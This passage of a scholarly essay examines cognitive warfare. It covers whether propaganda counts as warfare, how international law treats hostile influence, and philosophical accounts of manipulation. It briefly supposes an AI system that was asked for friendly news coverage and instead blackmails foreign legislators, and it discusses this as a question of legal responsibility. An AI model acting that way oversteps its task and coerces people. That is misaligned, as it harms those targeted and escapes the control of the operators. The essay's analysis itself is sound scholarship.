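| A covert ten-year campaign that leaves a population indifferent to losing a province | Warfare | Warfare, if part of the war effort | Not warfare |

None of the five would pass Rid's test of lethality on its own. He would count the guns around the town as acts of war and the leaflets as an aid to them.

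There is little dispute that dropping leaflets during a siege is part of warfare. In May 2026 a Russian drone dropped propaganda leaflets, printed to look like Ukrainian banknotes, on the city of Shostka. A photograph of this accompanies *The battle for the mind*, from the European foreign-policy research group ECFR. The drone was clearly taking part in a war, and recognizing this doesn't require a theory of cognitive warfare.

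Unlike most of the messages in this debate, a forged order to surrender doesn't change whether the soldiers want the town or think they can hold it. They open the gates because they believe their own king has told them to. If the besiegers stand ready to storm the walls and the garrison had been ready to resist, Žilinčík's condition for war is met before anyone fires, and the forgery is a ruse within that war. In peacetime, with no army behind the forger, the same letter is a fraud. So on the narrow view, whether the forgery is warfare depends on the circumstances in which it is used.

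*The bribed general* shows that the broad definition covers more than information. The attacker has not lied to him or threatened him, and may not have changed his opinion of the war. He prefers the money, though his men would have fought. Szafranski's general definition covers the bribe, since it is a nonlethal way of getting the adversary to behave as the attacker wants, but it also seems to cover a generous peace offer to the general's government. Most people would want to treat the two differently, because the general is selling something that is not his. That is an objection to betrayal, and it would apply equally in a business deal.

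True facts broadcast openly are the hardest case for Szafranski. A hostile government's radio station and an ordinary one might broadcast the same accurate report of a garrison's losses, the first because the government wants the town to fall and the second as part of the evening news. On his account, only the first is waging warfare, though no listener could tell the reports apart and neither station has deceived anyone. A soldier persuaded by the report to go home has responded to the truth about his situation. It is difficult to see what a defence against the broadcast would protect, other than the soldier's ignorance.

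*The covert ten-year campaign* is the hardest case for the view that warfare requires violence. Suppose a foreign government pays for films, schoolbooks and friendly commentators that mention a province only as a dull and expensive place. After ten years, voters no longer care about the province, and their government cedes it by treaty. Szafranski would call this warfare of the highest skill. Žilinčík would not call it warfare, but his alternative, subversion, fits badly too. He defines subversion as creating or deepening conflict inside a society, whereas these voters have stopped quarrelling about the province. He might call the campaign an effort to drain away pride, which keeps people attached to costly goals. That describes the mechanism well enough, but it isn't subversion as he defines it.

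Whether the campaign counts as warfare could depend on how it ends. With a treaty, the ten years of films are successful persuasion, though dishonest about who paid for it. If the foreign government instead marched in soldiers who were ready to shoot anyone who resisted, the march would be a use of force even if nobody resisted, and the films would then look like preparation for an invasion.

### What the label changes

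Calling an activity "warfare" can affect which part of government runs it. Kennan wanted the State Department to direct political warfare, but Armstrong complains that officials have tended to see anything called psychological warfare as a matter for soldiers. Classification can also affect funding. Cole Livieratos, an American army officer, writes in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Is Cognitive Warfare Dead on Arrival?* (2026) that Congress cut the armed forces' budget for information operations by 74% between 2009 and 2015, partly on the ground that these were not "traditional or appropriate military roles". Calling the same activities warfare makes them sound much more traditional. Livieratos suspects that it also helps the armed forces avoid asking why earlier efforts under other names failed. He argues that a new name would not make the effects of messages any easier to measure,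 so Congress is likely to go on seeing information programmes as easy cuts.

Calling something warfare also affects which responses people consider. A country that thinks someone is waging war on it may look for something to strike. Although Warren is interested in widening the definition, he says "was that an act of war?" is the wrong question about an attack like the one on Sony. He would ask what response is appropriate and how to prevent another attack. Whether a state may lawfully respond with force depends on legal tests that don't follow either definition.

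*Beyond Cognitive Warfare* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) similarly objects that a single warfare label hides the different ways manipulation works on people, and it argues for protecting their judgement in advance. Žilinčík wants officials to ask which emotion a campaign is meant to arouse, whether it does, and whether that emotion leads people to do anything disruptive. If it doesn't, they can leave the campaign alone. Propaganda is cheap to produce, so a government that treats every piece as an attack will spend far more on defence than the attacker spends on the campaign.

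Treating influence as warfare puts freedom of speech at risk because hostile messages travel through ordinary citizens. If a foreign government's broadcast is an act of war, it is unclear how to regard a voter who agrees with it and repeats it to her neighbours, especially since she may have reached the same opinion on her own. A government that accepted Szafranski's description of the adversary could class her with the enemy for being uncooperative. Szafranski saw this danger and expected Congress to ban the use of information weapons against Americans. Žilinčík warns that the term "cognitive warfare" may be worse in this respect than earlier buzzwords, because it could lead people to treat every attempt to influence thought as warfare. Schneier (2013), in *Book Review*, described a somewhat similar problem in the debate over computer attacks, where people were using frightening talk of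 cyber war to justify major changes in how the internet was organised and governed.

Public opinion might restrain a government more from lying than from other wartime acts. In a CBS News poll of February 2002, which Livieratos cites, 74% of Americans disapproved of their government using disinformation or false stories. In other polls from the period, only 24% disapproved of strikes on terrorists that were likely to kill civilians. The comparison is rough, because the questions were different and were asked a few months after the attacks of 11 September, but it suggests that many people do not regard lying as a milder weapon that a government may use more freely than bombs.

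Žilinčík's remedy carries some of the same risk, because it would have officials decide how angry, proud or frightened their citizens ought to be. He wants governments to monitor the emotions of their own societies, suppress those that divide people and cultivate those that unite them, including fear of outsiders where it does so. He presents this as a more proportionate response than warfare, and it may well be.

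## How international law classes hostile influence

International lawyers seldom need to decide what warfare is, because the treaties they apply use narrower terms ("force", "armed attack", "armed conflict", "attack"), each with its own test and consequences. A government can break the law without using force, for example by financing a foreign rebellion. An army that lies to a besieged garrison in wartime usually breaks no law. A single legal verdict on all hostile influence is therefore likely to be wrong. Few of the writers surveyed in *Defining Cognitive Warfare* address lawfulness directly, and the most common view among those who do is that it has to be judged case by case. One minority considers cognitive warfare broadly lawful because no treaty expressly forbids it, and another considers it inherently unlawful.

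### Force and armed attack

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against each other. Article 51 preserves their right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Much legal discussion of these thresholds goes back to the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in *Military and Paramilitary Activities*, usually known as *Nicaragua*. The case concerned American support for the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The court reserved the term "armed attack" for "the most grave forms of the use of force". It held that arming rebels might be a use of force but not an armed attack, and that merely giving them money was not a use of force.

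Messages rank even lower on this scale. CCDCOE's *Scenario 17*, part of an online legal toolkit from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, limits "force" to armed force and to operations of comparable scale and effects. Lawyers generally take "effects" to mean those that weapons have, such as death, injury and destruction. A broadcast that persuades a garrison to go home causes none of these, even if the province is lost just as it would be in an invasion. When states drafted the Charter in 1945, they rejected a Brazilian proposal to extend Article 2(4) to economic measures, which can do great harm without weapons.

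The *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* (2013) applies the same reasoning to computer operations. Twenty scholars and practitioners, directed by Michael Schmitt, spent three years writing its 95 rules and commentary. A second edition, *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), added the law of peacetime. Both editions state that psychological operations are not a use of force if they destroy nothing and aim only to undermine confidence in a government. Governments often cite the manuals, but neither binds any state.

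Stratagem's *Cognitive warfare and the use of force* points out that the threshold matters mainly because of Article 51, which permits self-defence against an armed attack. If a campaign of films counted as an armed attack, the victim state could lawfully bomb the studio that made them, if doing so were necessary and proportionate. A message breaches Article 2(4) if it threatens unlawful force, as Göring's 1939 threat to bomb Prague would today.

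### Intervention and the meaning of coercion

International law also forbids states to intervene in each other's affairs. According to the International Court of Justice, an intervention is unlawful when it uses "methods of coercion" to influence matters that each state may decide freely, such as its political system or foreign policy. Whether to keep claiming a province is one of those matters, so arguments about hostile influence are mostly about whether it is coercive.

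Strategists use "coercion" to mean changing an opponent's choice by threatening or inflicting harm, but lawyers use the word differently when they decide whether an intervention is unlawful. The United States cut Nicaragua's sugar quota by 90% and later banned all trade with the country, but the International Court of Justice declined to treat this economic harm as unlawful intervention. Secretly altering another country's vote count threatens nobody, yet Australia, Denmark and the Czech Republic all give it as an example of intervention.

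CCDCOE's *Prohibition of intervention* collects governments' official positions, which disagree about where influence becomes coercion:

| Position | What makes interference coercive | Propaganda and disinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, 2022 | It deprives a state of free choice, compels it or imposes an outcome | Persuasion and propaganda are not coercive |
| Costa Rica, 2023 | It removes the capacity for "free and informed choices" | Hostile propaganda and false news can be coercive |
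| Denmark, 2023 | It can compel a state to do what it otherwise would not | Persuasion and criticism are not enough |
| African Union, 2024 | It aims to "impose restraints on the will" of a state | Depends on the case |
| Austria, 2024 | It seeks to make a state act involuntarily | Large-scale disinformation can be coercive |
| Czech Republic, 2024 | It aims to take away a state's control of its own affairs | Propaganda and persuasion are not coercive |

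Tallinn Manual 2.0 takes a position close to those of Canada and Denmark. It distinguishes coercion, which compels a state, from propaganda, which only influences what the state does voluntarily. It makes an exception for propaganda designed to incite civil unrest, which it says would probably be intervention.

None of this gives a clear answer for the covert ten-year campaign that leaves voters indifferent to losing a province. On the Danish view it looks lawful, because the state gave up the province voluntarily and its ministers never felt any pressure. But felt pressure can't be essential, because people whose votes a foreign power has secretly altered don't feel any either, since they believe they chose their own government.

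A better reason for treating the cases differently is that vote-tampering takes the decision away from voters, whereas voters who are lied to still make it themselves. Those who favour a wider test can cite Costa Rica's word "informed" and reply that whoever controls what voters know may control the result just as surely. That is partly an empirical claim, and studies of online influence campaigns have so far given it little support.

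In Austria's example of intervention, one state spreads lies about corruption in another's government until that government resigns. The example is of limited help with the case of the province, because the ministers presumably wanted to stay in office and felt forced out, while in the province case no unwilling party is left at the end. If lawyers ask whether the victim acted against its will, they will miss the campaigns that change that will most completely. They could ask instead what the state would have done without the campaign, but then all successful diplomacy would count as intervention.

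The law of treaties treats deception and coercion as separate grounds for invalidity. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty obtained by an unlawful threat of force is void. A state that signed because another negotiating state defrauded it may invoke the fraud to invalidate its consent, and a separate article covers bribed negotiators. So if the government had ceded the province by treaty and an archivist later found the foreign plans, the government might have a claim for fraud even if no court would call the films coercive. It would have to show that the films deceived people, not just that they made the province look dull, and that this deceit led to the treaty.

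Proving causation is a problem for claims of intervention too. CCDCOE's conditions for intervention include a causal link between the coercive act and its effect on the target state, but the African Union and Costa Rica hold that an unsuccessful attempt is enough. Researchers who could see which posts appeared in people's feeds still struggled to detect any effect, so strictly requiring causation would defeat most claims about influence.

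A victim might do better to complain about how the attacker prepared the messages than about the messages themselves. In *Neurotechnology and Cognitive Warfare*, Lewis and Kwik (2026) imagine a state hacking earbuds that record the wearer's brain activity. Such earbuds cannot read thoughts, but they can detect tiredness and loss of focus. A hostile state could use the readings to refine its profiles of the people it wants to influence. Lewis and Kwik report no consensus on whether influencing voters online is intervention. Roscini, whom they cite, argues that taking non-public data from another state's territory without consent is coercive in itself, though he admits that most lawyers would treat it as a question of territorial sovereignty. Britain and the United States do not accept that a cyber operation is unlawful merely because it takes place on another state's territory.

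A state that can prove intervention may protest, impose sanctions or take countermeasures. Countermeasures are acts that would otherwise be unlawful, taken to make the wrongdoer stop. They may not involve force, and the state must first be able to attribute the campaign to another state.

### Whether influence starts an armed conflict

The Geneva Conventions of 1949 apply to declared wars, to any other armed conflict between states, and to occupations, even those that meet no armed resistance. Had they been in force, they would have covered the German occupation of Prague, which some definitions of war exclude because the Czechoslovak government did not resist. They would not cover ten years of films without the use of troops. Lewis and Kwik say that cognitive warfare often remains below the threshold of armed conflict.

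Applying the law of armed conflict to such campaigns might not make their victims safer, because that law was made for people already at war and allows them a great deal of deception. Devidal (2026), in *“Cognitive warfare”*, writes as a policy adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of armed conflict. He accepts that armies may manipulate and deceive an enemy if they respect the rest of that law. He also insists that human rights law, including the rights to privacy and freedom of thought, applies in both peace and war. Human rights law would give a government that wanted to outlaw manipulation more to use than the law of armed conflict would.

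### Propaganda, ruses and perfidy

Article 49 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary". The ban on directing attacks at civilians therefore does not stop armies from sending them leaflets. Tallinn Manual 2.0 does not count psychological operations as attacks, and it treats leaflets and propaganda broadcasts as lawful even when civilians are the intended audience.

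Long practice supports this reading. Article 37 of the protocol lists misinformation as a lawful ruse, alongside camouflage and decoys. There is also a humanitarian reason, since a soldier who believes a leaflet and surrenders is more likely to survive than one who doesn't. Corn's *Cognitive Warfare* (2026), on AI-generated content in armed conflict, describes information operations as a "non-forcible method of war" for which the law leaves substantial room.

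Several rules still limit what an army may say:

- *Perfidy.* An army may not kill, injure or capture an enemy by inviting his trust in a protection that the law of war gives, and then betraying it. A forged order from the garrison's own king is normally a ruse, because it invites no such trust. An envoy who falsely announces that the king has made peace is on much more dangerous ground. The US Army's 1956 field manual called it treacherous to broadcast news of an armistice that did not exist.
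- *Terror.* Article 51 of the protocol forbids threats of violence whose primary purpose is to spread terror among civilians. The warnings of B-52 strikes on Iraqi divisions in 1991 were addressed to soldiers, so this rule did not cover them. It does not cover every frightening lie to civilians either. The Tallinn experts considered a false message that a deadly disease was spreading, and decided that it did not break the rule because it threatened no attack.
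- *No survivors.* A besieger may threaten to storm the walls, but not to kill everyone inside, including those who surrender.
- *Recruitment.* In occupied territory, the Fourth Geneva Convention forbids the occupier to use pressure or propaganda to persuade people to enlist in its forces.

Under Article 37, deception is perfidy only if it is used to kill, injure or capture someone. In an article republished by Asia Times, Gisselsson Nord and Rinaldi imagine a vaccination programme that secretly collects DNA so that an army can map insurgents' clans. They call this perfidy. It would be a shocking abuse of medical trust, and probably unlawful on other grounds, but it would not be perfidy unless the army used the deception for one of those purposes.

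*Nicaragua* shows how propaganda can become unlawful by encouraging crimes. In 1983 the CIA gave the contras a manual on psychological operations. It urged the rebels to behave well towards the population, but also advised them to "neutralize" judges and officials in front of assembled villagers and to provoke shootings at demonstrations to create martyrs. The Court did not object to the attempt to win people over, but held that by supplying a manual that recommended this violence, the United States had encouraged acts contrary to humanitarian law.

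Devidal's examples of cognitive operations include both messages and physical devices. In one, an operator spreads a false report of an attack through a crowd of civilians and turns a sound cannon on them so that they panic. A lawyer would assess the report and the cannon separately. The report might be an unlawful threat, depending on its content, including who was supposedly coming. The cannon affects people's bodies whatever they believe, and using it would be an attack if it was likely to injure them.

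An article in Just Security argues that lawyers should revisit the assumption that disinformation short of perfidy is generally permissible in armed conflict, because cyber operations and AI have changed the scale and reach of disinformation. Existing law can take some account of scale, since Article 57 of the protocol requires constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, not only attacks. It is much less clear how that duty applies to an operation that injures nobody but leaves a population unable to trust any news.

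### Could an influence system be an autonomous weapon?

States have argued about autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva for more than a decade without agreeing on what they are. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (draft, November 2026), Lundgren and Wood consider the most widely shared definition, using the American defence department's wording as their model. It covers any weapon system that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. They point out that a chatbot built for information operations could qualify, because it would select people online in a foreign country as its targets and engage them by sending each one tailored posts.

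Lundgren and Wood think it unhelpful to put this chatbot in the same category as a drone armed with missiles. But they also object to a narrower definition, proposed by Taddeo and Blanchard in 2022, that requires physical force against a physical target, because it would exclude electronic, cyber and cognitive attacks that can matter a lot in a modern war. They propose a broad basic definition to which regulators can add details, such as the system's degree of autonomy, whether its designers meant it to kill, and whether it acts on people's minds.

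This makes it easier to say which systems a rule covers, but it doesn't settle whether the chatbot is a weapon, because the basic definition covers only "machine-based weapon systems". A UN group of government experts has agreed a definition of *lethal* autonomous weapons that requires a system to engage targets in a way that results in loss of life. That would exclude almost any system that only sends messages. An army might still have to examine the chatbot, because Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges states to check the legality of any new "weapon, means or method of warfare". An automated campaign against an enemy's morale could be a method of warfare even if the software is not a weapon.

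### Who is responsible for what an AI system does

Lundgren and Wood hold that machines execute processes and do not make decisions in any legally relevant sense. Responsibility must then fall on people, companies or states. If an army runs the system, the state can hardly avoid responsibility. States are responsible for their armed forces even when soldiers exceed their orders, and it would be odd if they were not also responsible for software that soldiers switched on.

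Intention is harder to assign. Suppose an army's operators ask an AI system for friendly news coverage, and the system starts blackmailing members of a foreign parliament. The Czech position defines coercion as an activity "intended" to deprive a state of control, and nobody in this case intended that. Costa Rica's position would still cover the case, because it requires only that a state use coercive methods or eventually cause coercive effects.

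Corn (2026), in *Symposium on Cyber, International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, examines AI systems that deceive an enemy's sensors. Such a system might make a village look like a battery of guns, and the enemy might then shell it. The Oslo Manual, another set of rules written by experts, makes anyone who seizes control of a weapon responsible for its use to the extent of that control. Corn doubts that misleading the people who aim the weapon amounts to control. If it did, the attackers might have an excuse for failing to check their target. The deceiver may still have a duty to take precautions if the harm is foreseeable. Corn does not settle when anyone becomes responsible for a system that devises such deceptions itself.

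A state is less likely to be held responsible if a private group runs the system. In *Nicaragua* the Court found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras, and had helped choose their targets and plan their operations. The Court still did not attribute the contras' crimes to the United States, because the United States had not been shown to have "effective control" of the operations in which they occurred. By analogy, a government that gave a group a model, money and a list of audiences might not be responsible for what the group's AI agents then told those audiences. It would still be responsible for its own help, as the United States was for the manual.

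If a company's AI agents persuaded a population to give up a province, and no state directed them, the rule against intervention would not apply, because it binds only states. The victim state could sue or prosecute the company under its own law, if it could reach the company. It could also complain to the country where the servers are located. The African Union holds that states must exercise due diligence to stop others from using their territory for intervention, but it is doubtful that this duty would apply here, because the African Union defines intervention as something only states commit. A broader duty not to let one's territory be used to harm other states' rights might cover the case, but it would require only reasonable efforts, and only from a government that knew or should have known about the agents. If copies of them were running in a dozen countries, the victim would have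 to persuade each government to act.

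## Persuasion, manipulation and changed desires: what is done to the target

A campaign that changes what people want can be lawful and still wrong them. The soldiers who went home because they no longer cared who held the town would probably deny that they had been defeated and say they had changed their minds. Someone who knew that the besiegers had worked for years to bring this about might reply that their defeat was total, since they don't even want the town back. Political theorists have described this kind of outcome both as a change of mind and as a defeat, and philosophers have tried to say which methods of changing a person's mind would justify calling it a defeat.

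### Soft power and the third dimension of power

Joseph Nye, an American political scientist, wrote approvingly of changing what others want. He defines power as the ability to affect others to get the outcomes you want. A country can do this with threats or payments, but it can also attract and persuade others until they "want what you want", which Nye calls soft power. An article he wrote for EDUCAUSE, an American association for university computing, traces soft power to a country's culture, to its political values when it lives up to them, and to foreign policies that others see as legitimate. He places it at the far end of a spectrum that begins with coercion and passes through economic inducement and agenda setting, which can lead people to drop preferences that seem too unrealistic. Nye adds that soft power is rarely enough by itself.

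The British social theorist Steven Lukes took a hostile view of shaping people's desires, which he treated as a form of power. In *Power* (2005), an enlarged edition of his 1974 book, he distinguishes three dimensions of power, which a blog essay, *Lukes on power* (2010), summarises. Suppose a besieged town's council is deciding whether to resist. In the first dimension, the besiegers' friends on the council win the vote. In the second, which Lukes took from a 1962 article by Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, they keep the question off the agenda. In the third, nobody on the council thinks of resisting, because the besiegers have shaped what the townspeople want. Lukes considered this the supreme exercise of power. Observers see no conflict, and people willingly go along with things that seem contrary to their most basic interests.

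Nye and Lukes both describe a party that gets its way because others have come to want what it wants. Nye recommends this to governments as a supplement to armies and money, while Lukes treats it as domination that is hard to detect because the victims don't complain. Baumann and Cramer, in *Power, Soft or Deep?*, conclude that Nye's concept is too confused to be much use for analysis. But they think the power he was trying to explain, the power to influence people's will and not just their behaviour, is important and neglected, and they turn to Lukes for another way to describe it.

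The two evaluations differ partly because Nye was thinking of foreigners who admire a prosperous country, and Lukes of subordinate groups who accept their place. Lukes also requires that the outcome go against people's real interests, and someone has to decide what those interests are. An observer who decides overrules people who say they are content, but if the people decide, the third dimension disappears, because they see nothing wrong. Nye's term "attraction" is too broad, because it covers both a country that foreigners admire for its fair courts and one that secretly pays film-makers to pretend its courts are fair. To tell these cases apart, one has to look at how the desire changed.

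### Three accounts of manipulation

Philosophers usually place manipulation between rational persuasion and coercion, but they don't agree on what it is. *The Ethics of Manipulation*, an entry by the American philosopher Robert Noggle in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018, revised March 2026), reviews the main proposals.

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2018) proposes that manipulation is hidden influence, "the covert subversion of another person's decision-making power". The target isn't aware of the influence and could not easily become aware of it. This explains why people mind a disguised advertisement more than an open sales pitch. But most people would call a teenager's nagging for a new phone manipulative, even though the teenager hides neither the nagging nor its purpose.

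Another proposal is that manipulation is influence that bypasses reason. If this means influence that works without any deliberation, as people wrongly imagine subliminal advertising does, hardly anything counts as manipulation. Extending the definition to any influence that isn't rational includes too much, such as a frightening photograph on a cigarette packet or a clean shirt worn to a job interview.

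In 1996 Noggle proposed that beliefs, desires and emotions have ideals, and that manipulating someone means trying to make his fall short of them. A belief falls short if it is false, attention if it dwells on something less relevant to the choice, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. This fits Shakespeare's Iago, who gives Othello unwarranted jealousy as well as false beliefs. Michael Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, calls this the most influential account but argues that it fails in important cases. The account also doesn't easily explain nagging. In 2025 Noggle widened it to cover any influence that works by inducing a mistake, which includes nagging a parent into buying a phone against his better judgement.

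### Four messages

To test these accounts, imagine a mountain people of two million who want independence from a country ruled from a distant capital. The government in the capital wants them to stop wanting it, and considers four methods:

- *An honest argument.* A minister explains in public what independence would cost the region, and gives the evidence on the other side as well.
- *A true but selective one.* A newspaper prints accurate stories about small countries that went bankrupt, and none about those that prospered.
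- *A forged document.* A letter appears in which the independence leaders agree to divide the region's mines among themselves.
- *A slow change of taste.* For twenty years the government secretly pays for popular comedies in which anyone who cares about independence is elderly, badly dressed and tiresome. The comedies contain no false statements of fact.

| Method | Hidden influence? | Bypasses reason, strictly? | Induces faulty attitudes? |
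|---|---|---|---|
| Honest argument | No | No | No |
| Selective stories | Yes, if readers can't easily find out what is missing | No | Yes, if the editor means to mislead |
| Forged letter | Yes | No | Yes |
| Comedies | Yes | Mostly | Depends on whether contempt for independence is a mistake |

The forged letter is the clearest case of manipulation among the four, but the strict version of the bypassing account doesn't count it as manipulation, because the letter's readers reason quite well from a false premise. So does the commander who is deceived by reflexive control and decides to leave the town. Massimo Renzo, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, builds his account on this point. He thinks manipulators leave their victims' ability to respond to reasons intact and use it for their own ends.

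Whether the selective stories are manipulation depends on what the readers know. A barrister's speech is also one-sided, but the jury knows that another barrister will speak next. If readers know that the government owns the newspaper, its influence is hardly hidden, and they can allow for what it leaves out. On Noggle's account, the stories might still be manipulation because the editor intends to give a false impression, though by that standard many barristers also manipulate juries.

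The comedies are harder to judge. Putting the government's name in the credits would remove one kind of secrecy, but viewers might still not notice how twenty years of laughing at such people was affecting their own attitudes. On Noggle's 1996 version, producers who sincerely find the independence movement ridiculous aren't manipulating anyone, because they are passing on an attitude they think correct, but a cynic who made the same programme would be. Other philosophers prefer an objective standard, under which an attitude can be faulty even if the influencer thinks it correct. Applying that standard to the comedies requires knowing whether independence is worth wanting, which is what the two sides disagree about.

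Klenk has proposed instead that a manipulator is someone who doesn't care whether his method shows people reasons for doing what he wants. That describes producers who test each scene on an audience and keep whichever version lowers support for independence. It would also describe a minister who would say anything and gives the honest argument only because it did best in the polls. His listeners have still heard good reasons, so the objection seems to be to him rather than to his speech.

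### A people that stops wanting independence

Suppose the government uses only the comedies, and they reduce support for independence from 80% to 10% over the twenty years. The region keeps its own parties and newspapers throughout, and at the end it votes freely to remain. Its people are prosperous and content, and nobody has died or gone to prison. A historian then finds and publishes the files, and most people don't care.

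Whether the campaign harmed them depends on whether one judges it by their old values or their new ones. It helped them by their new values, because it spared them a long quarrel over something they don't want, but by their old values it took away what they cared about most, along with any wish to get it back. The contest models leave the same question open.

People's new values are a poor standard for judging the influence that produced them, because people who hold those values will approve of whatever produced them. If a rival government had paid for comedies that mocked the capital, and the whole region had come to want independence and won it, the people would have approved of that campaign too. The philosopher Jon Elster makes a general form of this objection to utilitarians who judge a policy by how well it satisfies desires. In *Sour Grapes*, he argues that if people's preferences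 adapt without limit, any policy will satisfy them, so their satisfaction can't show which policy to choose.

Elster's title comes from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls such a preference adaptive. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that the fox stops wanting the grapes unconsciously, not by choice, and that this relieves the discomfort of wanting what he can't have. People in bad circumstances can therefore report more well-being than their circumstances warrant. Elster insists that the fox would still have been better off with the grapes, however well he adapted to going without.

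Unlike the fox, who could not reach the grapes, the mountain people could have had self-government by voting for it, and somebody else talked them out of it. The comparison is useful mainly because it shows that contentment proves little. It also points to a disagreement that no theory of manipulation will settle. Anyone who believes that self-government is good for a people whether or not they want it, just as grapes feed a fox whatever he thinks of them, will say that the campaign did harm. Those who think it is valuable only to people who want it will find it hard to name what the mountain people have lost, unless the government goes on to do something they still mind, such as taking the mines.

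The old values aren't a much better standard for judging harm. People often change their aims without harming themselves. A man who wanted to be a priest at eighteen and is happily married with children at forty has no duty to regret the change. In the mountain region, many of those who wanted independence at the start have died, and the young never wanted it. For a woman of nineteen, the "old values" are her grandparents', so the campaign can't have frustrated any wish of her own for independence.

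Terlazzo (2016), in *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully*, avoids choosing between the two by looking at the options people had instead of what they ended up preferring, so nobody has to tell contented people that they are wrong to be content. If the government had banned the independence party while the comedies ran, the people's later indifference would look suspect. But the party and the ballot were there throughout, so her approach would give little reason to criticise what happened. That might be the right verdict, but people may not really be free to choose an option that everybody has learned to laugh at.

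A campaign can wrong people without leaving them worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that few philosophers, if any, think manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target, since most people object to manipulation even when it is for their own good. On this view, the government wronged the mountain people by making a decision that was theirs to make. The old values matter because the people who held them when the campaign began were entitled to decide the question, and would have refused the campaign if asked. Those values don't show that independence was better, and the grandchildren of the people who held them may have no complaint of their own.

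In *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and her colleagues, Klenk and Hancock object that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so anyone who claims a loss of autonomy needs evidence of it. The mountain people voted, and nothing shows that they voted thoughtlessly. But a traveller with a falsified map keeps the full use of his judgement and still ends up where the forger wanted him. The analogy answers the objection for the forged letter, though less well for the comedies, which did not falsify any information.

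### The objection from upbringing

The 80% who wanted independence at the start had learned to want it from songs, schoolteachers and grandparents, rather than working it out from first principles. Perhaps a nationalist movement had written the songs a century earlier to instill that desire. If shaping people's desires wrongs them, their own families had already wronged them, and the comedies only replaced one influence with another.

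Defenders of "nudges", small changes in how a choice is presented that steer people towards a better decision, similarly argue that some influence is unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of a man on his way to a job interview. His underground train is so crowded that he can't avoid bumping into people, but he deliberately bumps a rival candidate out of the door as it closes. He can't excuse this by saying that some bumping was unavoidable.

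This shows that deliberate influence isn't acceptable just because accidental influence is. But the nationalists who wrote the songs acted deliberately, as does a mother who teaches her son to share his toys, so something other than deliberateness must distinguish them from the government.

One possible explanation is the relationship between the two parties. Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is wrong when it breaks the terms of that relationship, and moral education is part of a parent's role. Skerker (2023) relies on a similar idea in *The Ethics of Military Influence Operations* when he defends comic books that American soldiers gave to children in the Philippines. The stories played on readers' emotions to keep teenagers from joining jihadist groups, and he thinks adults have a duty to protect the young from that kind of choice. A government that excused its treatment of two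 million adults in this way would be regarding them as children.

Another candidate is membership in the political community. Miller (2023), in *Characterising cognitive warfare*, holds that citizens have a right to address their own political community through the mass media and that foreigners don't. Citizens may jointly decide to listen to a foreign broadcaster, or have their elected government ban it. A foreign government's secret comedies are wrong by this test, but it doesn't settle the case of the mountain region, because the two sides disagree about whether they are one political community.

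Openness is a better test than either. The mother could tell her son what she is doing and why, and his upbringing would still work. The comedies would probably have lost much of their effect if viewers had been told at the end of each episode who had paid for it and why. The test has to be applied beforehand, though. Once the campaign has succeeded, people may read the files and not mind, as they did here, because not minding is one of the campaign's effects.

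### The argument from fewer deaths

Few philosophers hold that manipulation is always wrong on balance. If an interrogator can trick a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is, most people think he should. The case for changing an opponent's will instead of fighting likewise defends manipulation as a way to prevent greater harm, in this case from an army.

Much of the debate about this concerns "soft war", the subject and title of a 2017 collection edited by Michael Gross and Tamar Meisels. Lucas (2021), in *State Sponsored Hacktivism and the Rise of 'Soft' War*, defines it as warfare by means other than physical force, and models the name on Nye's soft power. In a lecture at Oxford, Gross (2017) said that soft power persuades, whereas most soft-war tactics, such as sanctions and cyber attacks, coerce by doing or threatening harm. The comedies fall between his categories, because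 they threaten nobody but don't rely on honest attraction either. In *Soft War*, a review for the US Naval War College, Norton (2019) doubted that the collection would persuade traditional security professionals to apply the law of armed conflict to such methods.

In his foreword, *Forward*, the political philosopher Michael Walzer (2017) observes that the rule against aiming weapons at civilians exists to minimise death and injury among the innocent, and he asks what becomes of it when the "weapons" cause neither, at least directly. Miller answers that the rule then has "much less purchase". He argues that in a just war a democracy may sometimes deliberately spread disinformation among innocent enemy civilians, for example to make them lose a well-founded confidence that their army can win. He requires that the disinformation work, that no less harmful method be available, and that the harm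 be proportionate to the purpose. In peacetime he would normally allow only defensive measures, truthful replies, and deception aimed at the officials responsible for the other side's campaign.

The comedies look much better than shelling the mountain region. Someone who is killed loses everything he valued and everything he might have come to value. Most of the region's people would surely have chosen the comedies if those had been the only two options.

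Force and influence are often not the only two options. A burglar who drugs a householder does less harm than one who stabs him, but he could also have chosen not to break in. A government that makes comedies to weaken an enemy's will to fight saves lives if it would otherwise have used artillery, but not if it would otherwise have had to negotiate. Past wars also give little reason to expect messages to replace force.

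The comparison with killing is most useful to someone who is entitled to kill. An army fighting a just war may kill enemy soldiers, so if it tricks them into surrendering, it has treated them better than it had to. Skerker describes a sincere offer of surrender to hopelessly outmatched troops as akin to a rescue. But the same army may not kill civilians, so it cannot justify lying to them on the grounds that killing them would be worse. Miller avoids this mistake because his argument relies on necessity and proportionality. He also accepts that covert campaigns outside war are usually a case of "dirty hands", in which someone does wrong for the sake of a greater good and the act remains wrong even when it is justified.

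### Civilians as the intended target

Skerker, who teaches at the US Naval Academy, is stricter than Miller about civilians. He offers military staff four questions about any planned message:

1. Is it deceptive, or likely to stir up emotions such as hatred?
2. If so, is the audience liable to deception, meaning that deceiving these people would not wrong them?
3. Is the purpose just?
4. Are the side effects proportionate to that purpose?

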